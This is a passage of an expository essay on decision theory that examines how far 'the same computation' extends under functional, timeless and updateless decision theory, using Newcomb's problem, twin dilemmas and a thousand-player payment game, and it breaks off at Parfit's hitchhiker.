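# Which computations count as the same decision procedure: the scope of a decision algorithm across time and agents

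## Decisions treated as outputs of a computation

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In most theories, the agent lists its possible acts, works out how good each would be, and does the best one. Since about 2009, a small group of writers has argued that an agent should instead think of itself as running a computation, and should choose as if it were settling what that computation returns everywhere it runs. If a copy of the agent in another room runs the same computation, the agent should expect its own choice to settle the copy's choice as well.

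The phrase "that computation" in this advice is imprecise. An agent making a choice goes through one particular physical process, runs a certain program on certain data, and uses a general way of reasoning that many others may use on different data. Any of these could reasonably count as "the computation", but they differ greatly in which times and agents they cover. Here, a decision procedure is the process that takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns a choice. An instance is one physical run of a computation, at one place and time. The problem of scope is to determine which instances count as runs of the same decision procedure.

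### The twin and the predictor

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) introduces its theory with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. An agent and her twin are in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and must each cooperate or defect. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The agent's winnings are as follows, with dollars standing in for whatever she values, and the twin's mirror them.

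| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act with the best expected effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the motive that a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". Nothing the agent does in her room affects the twin, so her probability *q* that the twin cooperates is the same whichever act she considers. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000*q*, and defecting is worth $1,001,000*q* + $1,000(1 − *q*), which equals $1,000,000*q* + $1,000. Defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is. The twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each leaves with $1,000.

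An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act she would be most pleased to learn she had taken. If she learned that she had cooperated, she would infer that her twin had too and expect $1,000,000. She would expect only $1,000 if she learned that she had defected, so she cooperates.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses the output of her decision function that would have the best results wherever that function affects the outcome. An FDT agent recognizes that the same reasoning is taking place in both rooms and considers which conclusion it should reach. If it ends in cooperation, both players get $1,000,000, and if it ends in defection, both get $1,000. She therefore cooperates, as the EDT agent does after comparing the same two payoffs, but for a different reason.

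The other standard case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box A holds $1,000. An opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has now left, and the contents can no longer change. Should the agent take both boxes, or only box B?

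A CDT agent takes both boxes. The contents of box B are already in place, and whatever the chance that it is full, taking box A as well adds $1,000. An EDT agent takes only box B because she treats her choice as evidence about what it contains. Given that she takes only box B, it is 99% likely to be full, for an expected $990,000. Given that she takes both, she has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, which averages $11,000. An FDT agent compares the same two sums and also takes only box B, because she holds that the predictor has in effect modeled her decision function, so the prediction varies with the function's output.

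The four possible prizes are the same as in the twins' table, with a full box in place of a cooperating twin. Yudkowsky and Soares credit David Lewis with showing in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

Defenders of CDT do not reject the theory because its agents end up poorer. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, restates the standard view that an agent would sometimes be better off irrational. For example, a blackmailer has no reason to threaten a man who would irrationally let her ruin him rather than pay. On this view, Newcomb's predictor pays people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor pays for a predicted act, regardless of how the agent arrives at it. This dispute is unresolved. The scope of "that computation" is a separate problem for people who already side with FDT.

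### Why the evidential and functional rules differ

EDT and FDT agree so far, but they differ on an old example called the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, a lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000.

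This is Newcomb's problem with new labels, and the EDT agent's expected values are again $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. So she refrains, though refraining does not protect her. The CDT and FDT agents both smoke. The FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes here because, when she imagines a different output, she lets the predictor's forecast change with it but holds the lesion fixed.

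Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think the example is badly confused. They argue that the agent in it must be ignorant of her own desires, and that nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents, so the correlation that deters them from smoking could not exist. They put more weight on a case called XOR blackmail. A house is rumoured to have termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor learns whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either the house is clean and she will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. The owner receives the letter and must decide whether to pay.

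The EDT agent pays, because paying after receiving this letter is evidence that her house has no termites. The FDT agent asks which facts depend on the output of her decision procedure, and finds that the letter's arrival does but the presence of termites does not. If *t* is the probability of termites, a procedure that returns "pay" costs her 1,000,000*t* + 1,000(1 − *t*) on average, and one that returns "refuse" costs 1,000,000*t*, so she refuses. Her choice depends entirely on which facts she treats as depending on the output, and the theory looks good in these cases because those facts are easy to list.

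### From timeless to functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky had mentioned a "timeless decision theory" in discussions on LessWrong before anyone had published a full statement of the idea. Wei Dai, who saw little hope that it would be published soon, put together an alternative. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) writes the agent's source code as S, everything it remembers and perceives as an input X, and its decision as an output Y. Any program that calls S on X will receive Y. Dai then treats the universe as one large program that contains S. The agent looks for every place where that program calls S on X, and returns the Y that makes the whole run best by the agent's preferences.

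Dai also considered programs that do not call S itself. A program might call another subroutine, S′, that always gives the same output as S on the same input, in which case the choice of Y has consequences there too. S′ can also be logically related to S if it matches S on only some inputs, or returns only the first bit of S's output. Dai relied on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to work out the consequences in such cases, and acknowledged having no theory of it. The proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent judges each possible response by its expected value before any observation was made.

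Yudkowsky followed in August 2009 with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a summary of his own theory. In one sentence, timeless decision theory (TDT) tells an agent to treat its choice as settling what an abstract computation returns, both in the agent itself and in every other run or simulation of it.

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) extends causal networks to include the results of abstract computations. Yudkowsky begins with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Suppose an observer knows the exact initial state of each machine but has not done the multiplication. By the usual rules for causal diagrams, the display on Mars should give her no further information about the display on Venus. Yet if she learns that the Mars machine shows 56,088, she will correctly conclude that the Venus machine shows it too. Yudkowsky therefore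 adds a node for the result of the abstract multiplication and makes both displays depend on it. He represents an agent's decision with the same kind of node, and an agent using the extended network takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

FDT came out of the same conversations. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) call it a generalisation of UDT and a successor to TDT. In their version, many systems can implement the same function, so an agent should imagine all the implementations changing together.

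### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the link between physical systems that compute the same function. They say that the behaviour of both systems subjunctively depends on that function. Their example is two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other will also show 7336, however far apart the calculators are and however different their circuits.

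Two calculators can agree without a common cause. Any two on Earth owe much to the same history, but if humans and some distant species had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would agree as well. On this account, causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe in Paris who copies down what a calculator shows would have written something else had it shown something else.

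Correlation alone does not make two things outputs of the same computation. Suppose the calculator in Paris is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green one instead, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the lesion in the smoking problem is like the calculators' colour, while the predictor in Newcomb's problem is like their sum. The comparison is imperfect for the predictor, who may work from a mental model or notes on scratch paper instead of running the agent's function. Her errors weaken the connection, much as a cosmic ray in the circuitry would weaken the connection between calculators, but Yudkowsky and Soares hold that enough of it survives to matter.

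Written out, the three rules differ only in what the agent supposes while computing the expected value of an act *a*. Let V be the value of the outcome and *x* what the agent has observed:

- EDT: E(V | OBS = *x*, ACT = *a*)
- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

The bar means "given". The "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the agent sets a variable directly in a diagram of the world and recalculates only the variables downstream of it. The CDT agent sets the variable for her own physical act, while the FDT agent sets the variable for the output of her decision function on the inputs *P* (her probabilities), *G* (her diagram) and *x*. That output variable may have arrows to a twin's act or a predictor's forecast as well as to her own act.

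Yudkowsky and Soares also explain the difference in terms of types and tokens, a distinction they take from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A type is a general pattern, and its tokens are its particular occurrences. For example, the word "and" printed twice on a page is one type and two tokens. A CDT agent asks what would follow if this token, her act here and now, were different, while an FDT agent asks what would follow if the type were different. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the FDT agent chooses a policy, a complete rule that assigns a choice to every possible observation, but they set this version aside in the paper.

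### Supposing the impossible

A function has only one output for a given input, and that output could not have been different. If the agent's function returns "cooperate", then its returning "defect" is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equaling 7337. But to weigh her options, the agent has to suppose that the function returns each of them in turn.

A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose "if" part is impossible. *Counterpossibles*, Kocurek's survey of the subject, explains that the standard theories make every counterpossible vacuously true. These theories test a counterfactual by looking at the nearest possible worlds where its "if" part holds, and a counterpossible has no such worlds. The counterpossibles "if my function returned defect, I would get $1,000" and "if my function returned defect, I would get $1,001,000" are therefore both true on these theories, so an agent cannot use them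 to choose.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of reasoning from impossible suppositions the "main drawback" of FDT relative to CDT. They consider avoiding such suppositions by having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different function, which is possible. This fails in Newcomb's problem because the predictor has studied the function she actually uses. For the prediction to match her action, she must imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts as if it behaved like the substitute, which again requires an impossible supposition.

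They regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because mathematicians do not yet know which of the two is impossible, while an agent near the end of her deliberation may have a very good idea what her function returns.

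The paper therefore assumes that the agent already has a correct diagram of what depends on what, and requires only that she imagine changes in "all and only those things" that subjunctively depend on the output of her procedure. Pearl showed how to work out causal diagrams from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Soares and Levinstein add that a full statement of FDT needs a notion of similarity between algorithms. They already use one in the twin case, where the other prisoner runs "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm.

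The economist Robin Hanson had already raised the difficulty in his October 2009 post *What Program Are You?* A commenter asked whether "that computation" means all the places in spacetime where this particular input comes up, or all uses of the TDT framework. Yudkowsky replied at length in the thread and called TDT "very much a partial solution".

An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows why it matters what "that computation" refers to. An agent values being fit at $1,000,000, which takes a few dozen gym visits (say 36), and values skipping any one visit at $1,000. If her decision today settles only today's visit, skipping gains her $1,000, and one visit more or less will not make her fit. If it settles all 36, going is worth $1,000,000 and skipping is worth $36,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say she should go, provided there are "no relevant differences" between today's decision and the later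 ones. But next week she will have different memories and the date will have changed. A strict reader could say that her function will then have a different input, while a looser reader could say that she will be using the same reasoning again. "That computation" might mean the current run, every run of the same function on the same input, or every use of the same way of reasoning. Unless the meaning is specified, she cannot determine what changes with her output, or whether the rule requires her to go to the gym.

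## Three readings of "that computation" and what each recommends

The three possible meanings differ in which choices they link. Linked choices are choices that an agent treats as varying together with her own when she compares her options. Suppose she is running a decision function *f* on an input *x*. Her linked choices are then:

- on the single-instance reading, only the choice she is making now, in this run;
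- on the all-instances reading, the outputs of every run of *f* on *x*, anywhere in space and time;
- on the framework-wide reading, every choice that anyone makes by the same decision theory or way of reasoning, even if their programs, data and circumstances differ from hers.

Each set contains the one above it. On every reading, the ordinary effects of a linked choice change along with it, so if the agent links a copy's payment to her own, she also supposes that the copy's money changes hands.

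### A game with a thousand players

A thousand people each decide, once and in private, whether to pay $100. Every payment gives $1 to each of the thousand, including the person who paid. One of these people cares only about her own money. She treats *k* of the choices, including her own, as linked and holds the rest fixed. Linked choices always match.

Let *m* be the number of people outside the set who pay. If she pays, all *k* pay, so she receives *k* + *m* dollars and spends 100. If she refuses, all *k* refuse, and she receives *m* dollars. Paying therefore changes her net gain by *k* − 100 dollars, whatever *m* is, so she should pay if *k* is more than 100.

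Now suppose 400 of the thousand use the same decision theory and fall into eight groups of 50. Everyone in a group runs the same program on exactly the same input, but some details differ between groups.

| Reading | Linked choices | Change from paying | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-instance | 1 | −$99 | Refuse |
| All-instances | 50 | −$50 | Refuse |
| Framework-wide | 400 | +$300 | Pay |

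Three agents could agree on every physical fact about this game and still arrive at these three figures, differing only in what they suppose when they imagine choosing differently. The first two readings recommend the same choice only because the groups are small. With 150 exact instances, paying would come out $50 ahead under the all-instances reading.

The assumption of selfishness matters too. Each payment costs one person $100 and hands out $1,000, so it raises the total by $900. Someone who cared about all thousand people equally would pay on any of the three readings.

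The all-instances verdict is awkward for anyone who thinks the twins in the prisoner's dilemma should cooperate. A member of any of the eight groups can do the same calculation, find that paying loses $50, and refuse. All 400 then refuse, although each would have gained $300 if all had paid. They are in the same position as the CDT twins, with groups in place of individuals. This problem is probably the best motivation for the framework-wide reading, but it doesn't show that TDT or FDT supports that reading.

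### The single-instance reading leads back to CDT

Some phrases in the original texts seem to refer to a single run. Yudkowsky has the agent consider the output of "the very same computation that is currently executing". The FDT agent in Yudkowsky and Soares reasons about what follows if "this very decision procedure" returns one answer or another.

An agent who took these phrases to mean a single run would make the same choices as a CDT agent. In the twins' dilemma, her twin's run is a different one, so she would hold it fixed and defect. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's modeling was also a separate process, so she would hold its result fixed and take both boxes.

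The same holds generally, because changing the output of one run changes the act it produces and the effects of that act, which is what a CDT agent changes when she sets the variable for her act. The exception is an agent who is unsure which instance she is. She might be the predictor's simulation, in which case her output might cause the box to be filled.

Neither text can mean a single run. Yudkowsky adds that the procedure operates "in every faithful instantiation of the same computation". The agent in Yudkowsky and Soares concludes that if this very procedure returns "one box", the predictor has probably filled box B, which would not follow if she were varying only her own run. When someone points at a printed word and asks how this word is spelled, they are asking about the word wherever it appears, and "this" works the same way here.

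### Where the texts support the wider readings

The formal parts of both theories favor the all-instances reading. Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm from a computation. "Multiply by X" is an algorithm, while "Multiply by X" with X set to 987 and 678 as the input is a computation, which has one fixed output. He warns that confusing the two could produce paradoxes, because one algorithm can return different outputs for different inputs. An agent who settles the output of her computation, in his sense, has already fixed the input.

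FDT's equation has the same feature because its inputs include the agent's observations. When those observations change from *x* to *y*, she sets a different variable. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she does not imagine her function could, "on the same input, have one output today and another tomorrow". In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky similarly reads UDT as saying that a computation counts all instantiations of itself, in all possible universes, that have received exactly the same inputs.

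A predictor may work out what *f* returns without running *f*, so a list of exact runs is not quite enough. Gary Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) quotes a version of Yudkowsky's rule that also covers "all instantiations of other computations dependent on that logical computation". In the payment game, the choice of someone who had resolved to pay if and only if he calculated that *f* returns "pay" would count as a fifty-first linked choice.

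Soares later distinguished a person from her decision procedure. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022), he doubts that he, as a whole person, controls the past, but he thinks his decision procedure can control what happens after each of its runs, including runs that took place long ago. He imagines a predictor who cannot work out everything about a person but can easily tell whether she will take one box. The whole person was never present in the predictor's past, but her algorithm, applied to a simple version of the problem, could have been. This is still the all-instances reading, though it depends on the input containing very little.

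Drescher had noticed how much this leaves undecided. Replying to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, he restated TDT in terms of a "suitably-specified" computation that a physical agent "approximately implements". To apply this version, someone must decide how to specify the computation and how rough the approximation can be.

The framework-wide reading is supported mostly by informal passages. Near the end of their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent ask, "What would the entire universe look like if the FDT algorithm behaved differently?" The question refers to the whole algorithm and doesn't mention her particular input. This may be shorthand, because when they discuss Newcomb's problem, they say the agent would take both boxes only if the FDT algorithm returned that answer on her own probabilities and diagram.

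Their closing examples are harder to explain as shorthand. The gym-goer has different memories each week, and ten voters in another example are described as sharing only their adherence to FDT. Both examples need links between choices whose inputs would differ under a strict definition of the input.

Yudkowsky reasons similarly in his own version of the smoking lesion. Chewing gum protects against throat abscesses, but a gene makes its carriers both chew gum and get abscesses. He supposes that carriers follow one decision theory and non-carriers another, and he gives each theory a single node in his diagram. A carrier named Mary asks whether Mary should chew gum, and one named Norman asks whether Norman should. Their inputs differ, but Yudkowsky argues that if "I" replaces both names, "in a sense they are the same computation". A carrier who imagines avoiding gum should therefore imagine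 every carrier avoiding it, and then avoiding gum would no longer be a sign of lacking the gene.

This reading covers more than exact instances but much less than every use of a theory. Mary and Norman are each answering the same question about themselves. Nothing in the argument links Mary's decision about gum to a decision Norman makes about a mortgage.

### From choosing an output to choosing a theory

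The framework-wide reading also changes the agent's question from "what should this output be?" to "which theory should be in use?" Suppose another follower of her theory is facing Newcomb's two boxes instead of the payment game. The question "What if my theory returned 'pay'?" doesn't cover him, because paying isn't one of his options. To include him, she has to imagine a change in how the theory turns situations into choices.

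The answer depends on which alternative theories she considers. If the only candidates are a theory on which all 400 users pay and one on which all 400 refuse, the first is better for her by $300. But the groups have different inputs, so a theory can assign them different actions. On a theory where her group refuses and the other seven pay, she would receive $350 and spend nothing, which is better for her than $300. A member of any other group could argue in the same way for a theory on which only his group refuses. If all eight groups act on this reasoning, nobody pays.

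So the framework-wide reading yields the $300 only if we add a rule that a theory must treat all of its users in this game alike. Adding that rule amounts to deciding that the differences between the groups do not count, but the phrase "same way of reasoning" was already supposed to settle whether they do.

Yudkowsky and Soares seem to reject the question about theories outright. Their agent asks, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?", not what would happen if she used a different process. They considered and rejected a variant, FDT′, in which the agent does consider using a different process. An FDT′ agent's actual decision function, *d*, goes through a list of functions that excludes *d* itself, works out how well she would do if she ran each of them instead, and then imitates the best one.

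In Newcomb's problem, suppose the list contains one function that always takes one box and another that always takes both. The predictor has studied *d*. If the agent imagines only that she herself runs a function from the list, neither the forecast about *d* nor the chance that box B is full changes. The function that takes both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead, so she imitates it. The predictor has probably foreseen this, so the agent will probably leave with $1,000.

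She can reach the other answer only by letting the forecast about *d* change too, which brings back the impossible supposition that FDT′ was meant to avoid.

She could instead imagine that she had been running the other function all along, so that the predictor would have studied that one. This is possible, and the comparison becomes $990,000 against $11,000. But the comparison shows which function would have been good to have from the start. She needs a further argument to show that *d* should imitate that function now.

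FDT′ also has the problem of scope. In the payment game, "what if a different function were used instead of mine?" could mean used by her alone, by her group of 50, or by all 400, and these readings give the same three figures as before.

### What FDT is supposed to assess

William MacAskill raises a related complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He says he cannot tell whether FDT is meant to assess acts, agents, characters, decision procedures, or the outputs of procedures, and he asks whether it assesses acts directly. He compares it with Hooker's rule consequentialism, which judges sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to those rules, so the right act need not be the one with the best results.

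MacAskill collects passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares seem to apply different standards: how much FDT agents gain, how agents would do on average if they faced a dilemma repeatedly, and which theory one would want a beloved daughter to follow. He thinks they mostly ask which procedure is best for an agent to run, and then judge acts by whether the acts fit that procedure.

If so, he argues, FDT is not really a rival to CDT and EDT, which assess acts directly. The best procedure to run also depends on the world. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, for example, he would want his child to follow a different theory. No human brain could do the calculations for any of these theories at every moment, so the best procedure would probably be a collection of rough rules.

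MacAskill prefers to assess acts, people and rules separately, each by its expected effects. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Being a cooperator may be better, for instance, because the dilemma will recur or because others can tell what sort of person one is. Neither reason applies in the payment game, which is private and happens once.

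He also mentions an alternative closer to rule consequentialism, in which the right rules are those that would produce the best outcome if all agents followed them. This would mean supposing that all thousand people pay, for a gain of $900 each. The framework-wide reading is similar, but it supposes a change only among the 400 who already use the theory.

Abram Demski replied to MacAskill in the comments on the post. He described FDT as an umbrella term, vague partly by design, and suggested that it can be taken to assess "the output of the algorithm given these inputs". This helps with the point about slow human brains, because one can ask which answer to a single problem would be best without requiring anyone to run FDT all day. Demski's suggestion is also very close to the all-instances reading.

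But Demski acknowledged that he and other supporters often use language that mixes the levels, because they think the levels should agree. The best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should take the best actions. Demski thinks MacAskill's distinctions clarify this argument but don't refute it.

The payment game is a difficult case for that answer. Paying loses the agent $50 if we assess it as the output of one algorithm on one input, but gains her $300 if we assess it as the output of a procedure shared by 400 people. A supporter of FDT therefore has to say which level of assessment decides whether the agent should pay.

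### FDT as a search over programs

Writing the theory as computer code may not remove the ambiguity. Suppose a program called Env represents the whole situation, taking a policy and returning the agent's payoff. The agent tries every candidate policy in Env and adopts the one with the highest payoff.

In the twins' dilemma, Env runs the policy twice, once for each prisoner. The policy "cooperate" scores $1,000,000 and "defect" scores $1,000, so the search selects cooperation. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, Env runs the policy once to decide whether to fill box B and again to decide which boxes to take. The search needs no special rule about linked choices, and it avoids the difficulty with FDT′ because the line of code that makes the prediction runs whichever policy the agent is trying.

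However, this version does not commit FDT to one reading. Whoever writes Env for the payment game must decide which of the thousand choices are runs of the agent's policy and which are fixed in advance. The search works the same way whatever they decide, but the scores change. If only one choice is a run of the policy, paying scores $99 less than refusing. If 50 are, it scores $50 less, and if all 400 are and they receive the same observation, it scores $300 more.

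Suppose instead that the programmer includes all 400 choices as runs of the policy, but gives each group a different observation. The search can now pick a policy under which the agent's group refuses and the other seven pay, which earns her $350. Before running the search, the programmer has to decide whether the observation should include the differences between the groups.

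## Which observations belong to the computation

A function returns one output for each input, so two people who run the same function can count on giving the same answer only if they have the same input. The more detail the input contains, the fewer people share it.

Suppose all thousand players in the payment game are copies of one person, made this morning. Their rooms are identical except that the doors are numbered from 000 to 999, and each copy has read the number on her door. As before, paying changes a copy's net gain by *k* − 100 dollars, where *k* is the number of linked choices. Whether she should pay depends on how much of the door number is part of the input.

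| Part of the number in the input | Copies with the same input | Change from paying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | +$900 |
| Last digit | 100 | $0 |
| Last two digits | 10 | −$90 |
| All three digits | 1 | −$99 |

If a copy puts everything she has seen into the input, she is the only person with that input, so the all-instances reading gives her the same advice as CDT. She would then keep her money because of the number on her door, which seems a poor reason. Even without door numbers, copies with ordinary senses would stop sharing an input within moments, because one room will be slightly warmer than the next or have a fly in it.

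*One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* points out that even a predictor who knew an agent's source code perfectly would be unlikely to know its exact observational state, because of random noise. If two runs of the agent's program count as the same computation only when their inputs are identical, a predictor who gets the room temperature wrong by half a degree has run a different computation, and the agent has no reason to link the prediction to its own choice.

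### What UDT counts as input

UDT began with the strictest answer, because *Towards a New Decision Theory* includes everything the agent remembers and perceives in the input X. The agent's source code S maps X to an output Y. The agent may not know which program the universe is, so Dai gives it a list of candidate programs and preferences about how they run.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a formula. On receiving X, the agent works out the expected utility of each possible output:

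EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

Here E is one way all the programs on the list might run, U(E) is how much the agent values it, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the agent returns Y on input X. M is the "mathematical intuition" that Dai left unexplained. The sum runs over every E, and the agent returns the Y with the highest total.

When the agent receives X, it does not lower the probability of any program on the list, as it would in an ordinary update. It uses X only to identify which calls to S it is now settling. Dai illustrates this with counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she gives the agent $10,000 if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. The agent starts with $100 and sees heads.

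Assume the predictor makes no mistakes. If S returns "pay" on the input "heads", the agent ends with $0 in the heads case and $10,100 in the tails case, an average of $5,050. If S returns "refuse", the agent ends with $100 either way. So the agent pays, although it already knows the coin landed heads. The strict definition of the input causes no problem here, because the predictor examined the agent's response to the same observation the agent later received.

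Leaving observations out of the input can make an agent do worse, as another of Dai's examples shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls, which are drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. If X contains the colours drawn so far, the agent can answer with the fraction of remaining balls that are red, and it scores about −7.98 over the ten draws, whatever the order of the colours. Without that information, the best it can do is answer one half every time, which scores −10.

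The agent at the urn needs its observations to answer well. The copy behind door 417 has no use for her door number, and including it in the input means that her computation no longer counts as the same one the other 999 copies are running. A good account of the input must let an agent respond to what she sees without treating everyone who sees something else as running a different computation.

### Choosing a whole policy

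In February 2010, Dai found a case in which the original theory, now called UDT1, failed because two copies of an agent saw different digits. Omega, the usual name for a powerful predictor in these puzzles, tells the agent that it has just copied her and numbered the copies 1 and 2, and that she is number 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

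A UDT1 agent has to work out what her output on input 1 implies about the output on input 2. Suppose she thinks that S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B, so both of her options seem worth nothing. Suppose instead she thinks that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B, and that S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Now both options seem worth $10, and she may as well choose A. But the other copy reasons the same way on input 2 and also chooses A, so neither gets any money.

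Dai's repair, UDT1.1, has the agent put the input aside and compare complete policies. In McAllister's notation, the agent now maximizes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where f assigns an output to every possible input. With two numbers and two letters there are four policies. Two of them give both copies the same letter and are worth nothing, while the other two are worth $10 to each copy. The agent breaks the tie by some fixed rule, say in favor of A for copy 1 and B for copy 2. Only then does she look up her own number. The other copy has made the same comparison and broken the tie in the same way, so they choose differently and both get paid.

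Some readers replied that UDT1 could also solve the problem, given a suitable mathematical intuition. A programmer could make the agent believe that S(2) is B whatever S(1) is, and that S(1) is A whatever S(2) is. Copy 1 would then choose A and copy 2 would choose B. This works only because the programmer has already solved the problem and written the solution into the agent's beliefs. Dai concluded that links between outputs are not always enough to coordinate even two copies who want the same thing. He offered UDT1.1 only for agents who share both source code and preferences, and doubted that the wider problem had a solution.

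The restriction to shared preferences matters in the payment game. Suppose a copy cares only about her own money, has not yet looked at her door, and thinks she is equally likely to be in any room. She gets $900 if everyone pays. If only one copy refuses, her expected gain is $899.10, because she would probably be one of the 999 who pay, so the best policy is for everyone to pay.

Once she sees that she is in room 417, she most prefers the policy under which everyone except 417 pays, which would bring her $999. Every other copy prefers an exception for her own room, and if they all act on that preference, nobody pays, just as with the eight groups. So the agent can get the $900 by choosing a policy only if she chooses it before her room number can affect what she wants.

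But in Dai's story, Omega gives the agent her number before she knows what the game is, and two readers on LessWrong argued about whether she has therefore already seen it when she chooses a policy. One pictured her storing the number unread and reading it only after choosing. The other doubted that an agent could or should forget what she had seen, and gave an example in which copy 1 dies if the letters match and copy 2 dies if they differ. Exactly one copy dies whatever they do, so before reading her number the agent has no preference among the four policies. After reading it, copy 1 wants the letters to differ and copy 2 wants them to match.

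The two readers eventually agreed to define the input as the information the agent has not yet received or processed, and to count everything she has already taken in as part of her decision procedure's source code. This definition makes the scope of the procedure depend on the order in which a program performs its steps. If two copies have each processed a different number, they have different source code under this definition, and UDT1.1 no longer applies to them.

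Yudkowsky and Soares, who also prefer policies, note that the choice matters in certain multi-agent dilemmas, though not in any they discuss. Their equation takes one observation at a time, and *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues that this makes FDT conflict with what its followers would precommit to. Someone who precommits can choose one policy for herself and any clones who will see different things, but FDT as written considers only what agents with her own observation history should do.

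Suppose the twins in the prisoner's dilemma wear different badges, one red and one blue. The twin in red sets the variable for FDT's output on "red", and the twin in blue sets the variable for its output on "blue". Unless their diagrams contain an arrow between the two variables, each twin holds the other's choice fixed and defects, and each gets $1,000. Suppose instead that each twin chooses a policy before looking at their badge. Cooperating on both colours earns each twin $1,000,000, while defecting on only one colour averages $500,500, so both cooperate whichever badge they wear.

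### Seeing the money first

In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor, still 99% accurate, has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave behind the $1,000 in box A on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

CDT and EDT both tell her to take everything, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Compared as policies, the options look different:

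| If B is full | If B is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |

An agent will find box B full 99% of the time if she would take only B on seeing it full, but 1% of the time if she would take both boxes. Her response to a full box therefore affects how likely she is to find it empty, so she has to consider both situations to work out the value of either response. If she ignores the cases in which the box is empty, taking the extra $1,000 on seeing a full box seems to have no downside.

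FDT's printed equation gives the same answer without listing policies, because the predictor examined the agent's response to exactly what she now sees. Let *q* be the probability that the agent would take both boxes if B were empty. Outputting "take only B" on the observation "full" is worth $990,000 + $10*q*, and outputting "take both" is worth $10,010 + $990*q*. The first is greater for any *q*.

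This conclusion is hard to accept when the money is in plain view. Schwarz observes that the agent knows the million is there, yet under FDT this knowledge is irrelevant, and the choice depends on what the box would contain on different assumptions about what FDT recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they feel somewhat drawn to the other answer, but they reply that the sort of agent who chooses it will see an empty box in 99 cases out of 100.

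They also point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. If she cannot see into the boxes, she faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where she takes one box and can expect $990,000. If she can see, the predictor knows that she will take both, and she can expect $11,000. So she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to keep the contents of a box out of her input, provided she puts on the blindfold before the predictor makes the forecast. An agent who chooses policies never has to pay to avoid information in this way.

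### Earlier and later selves

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure but takes place over a longer time. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

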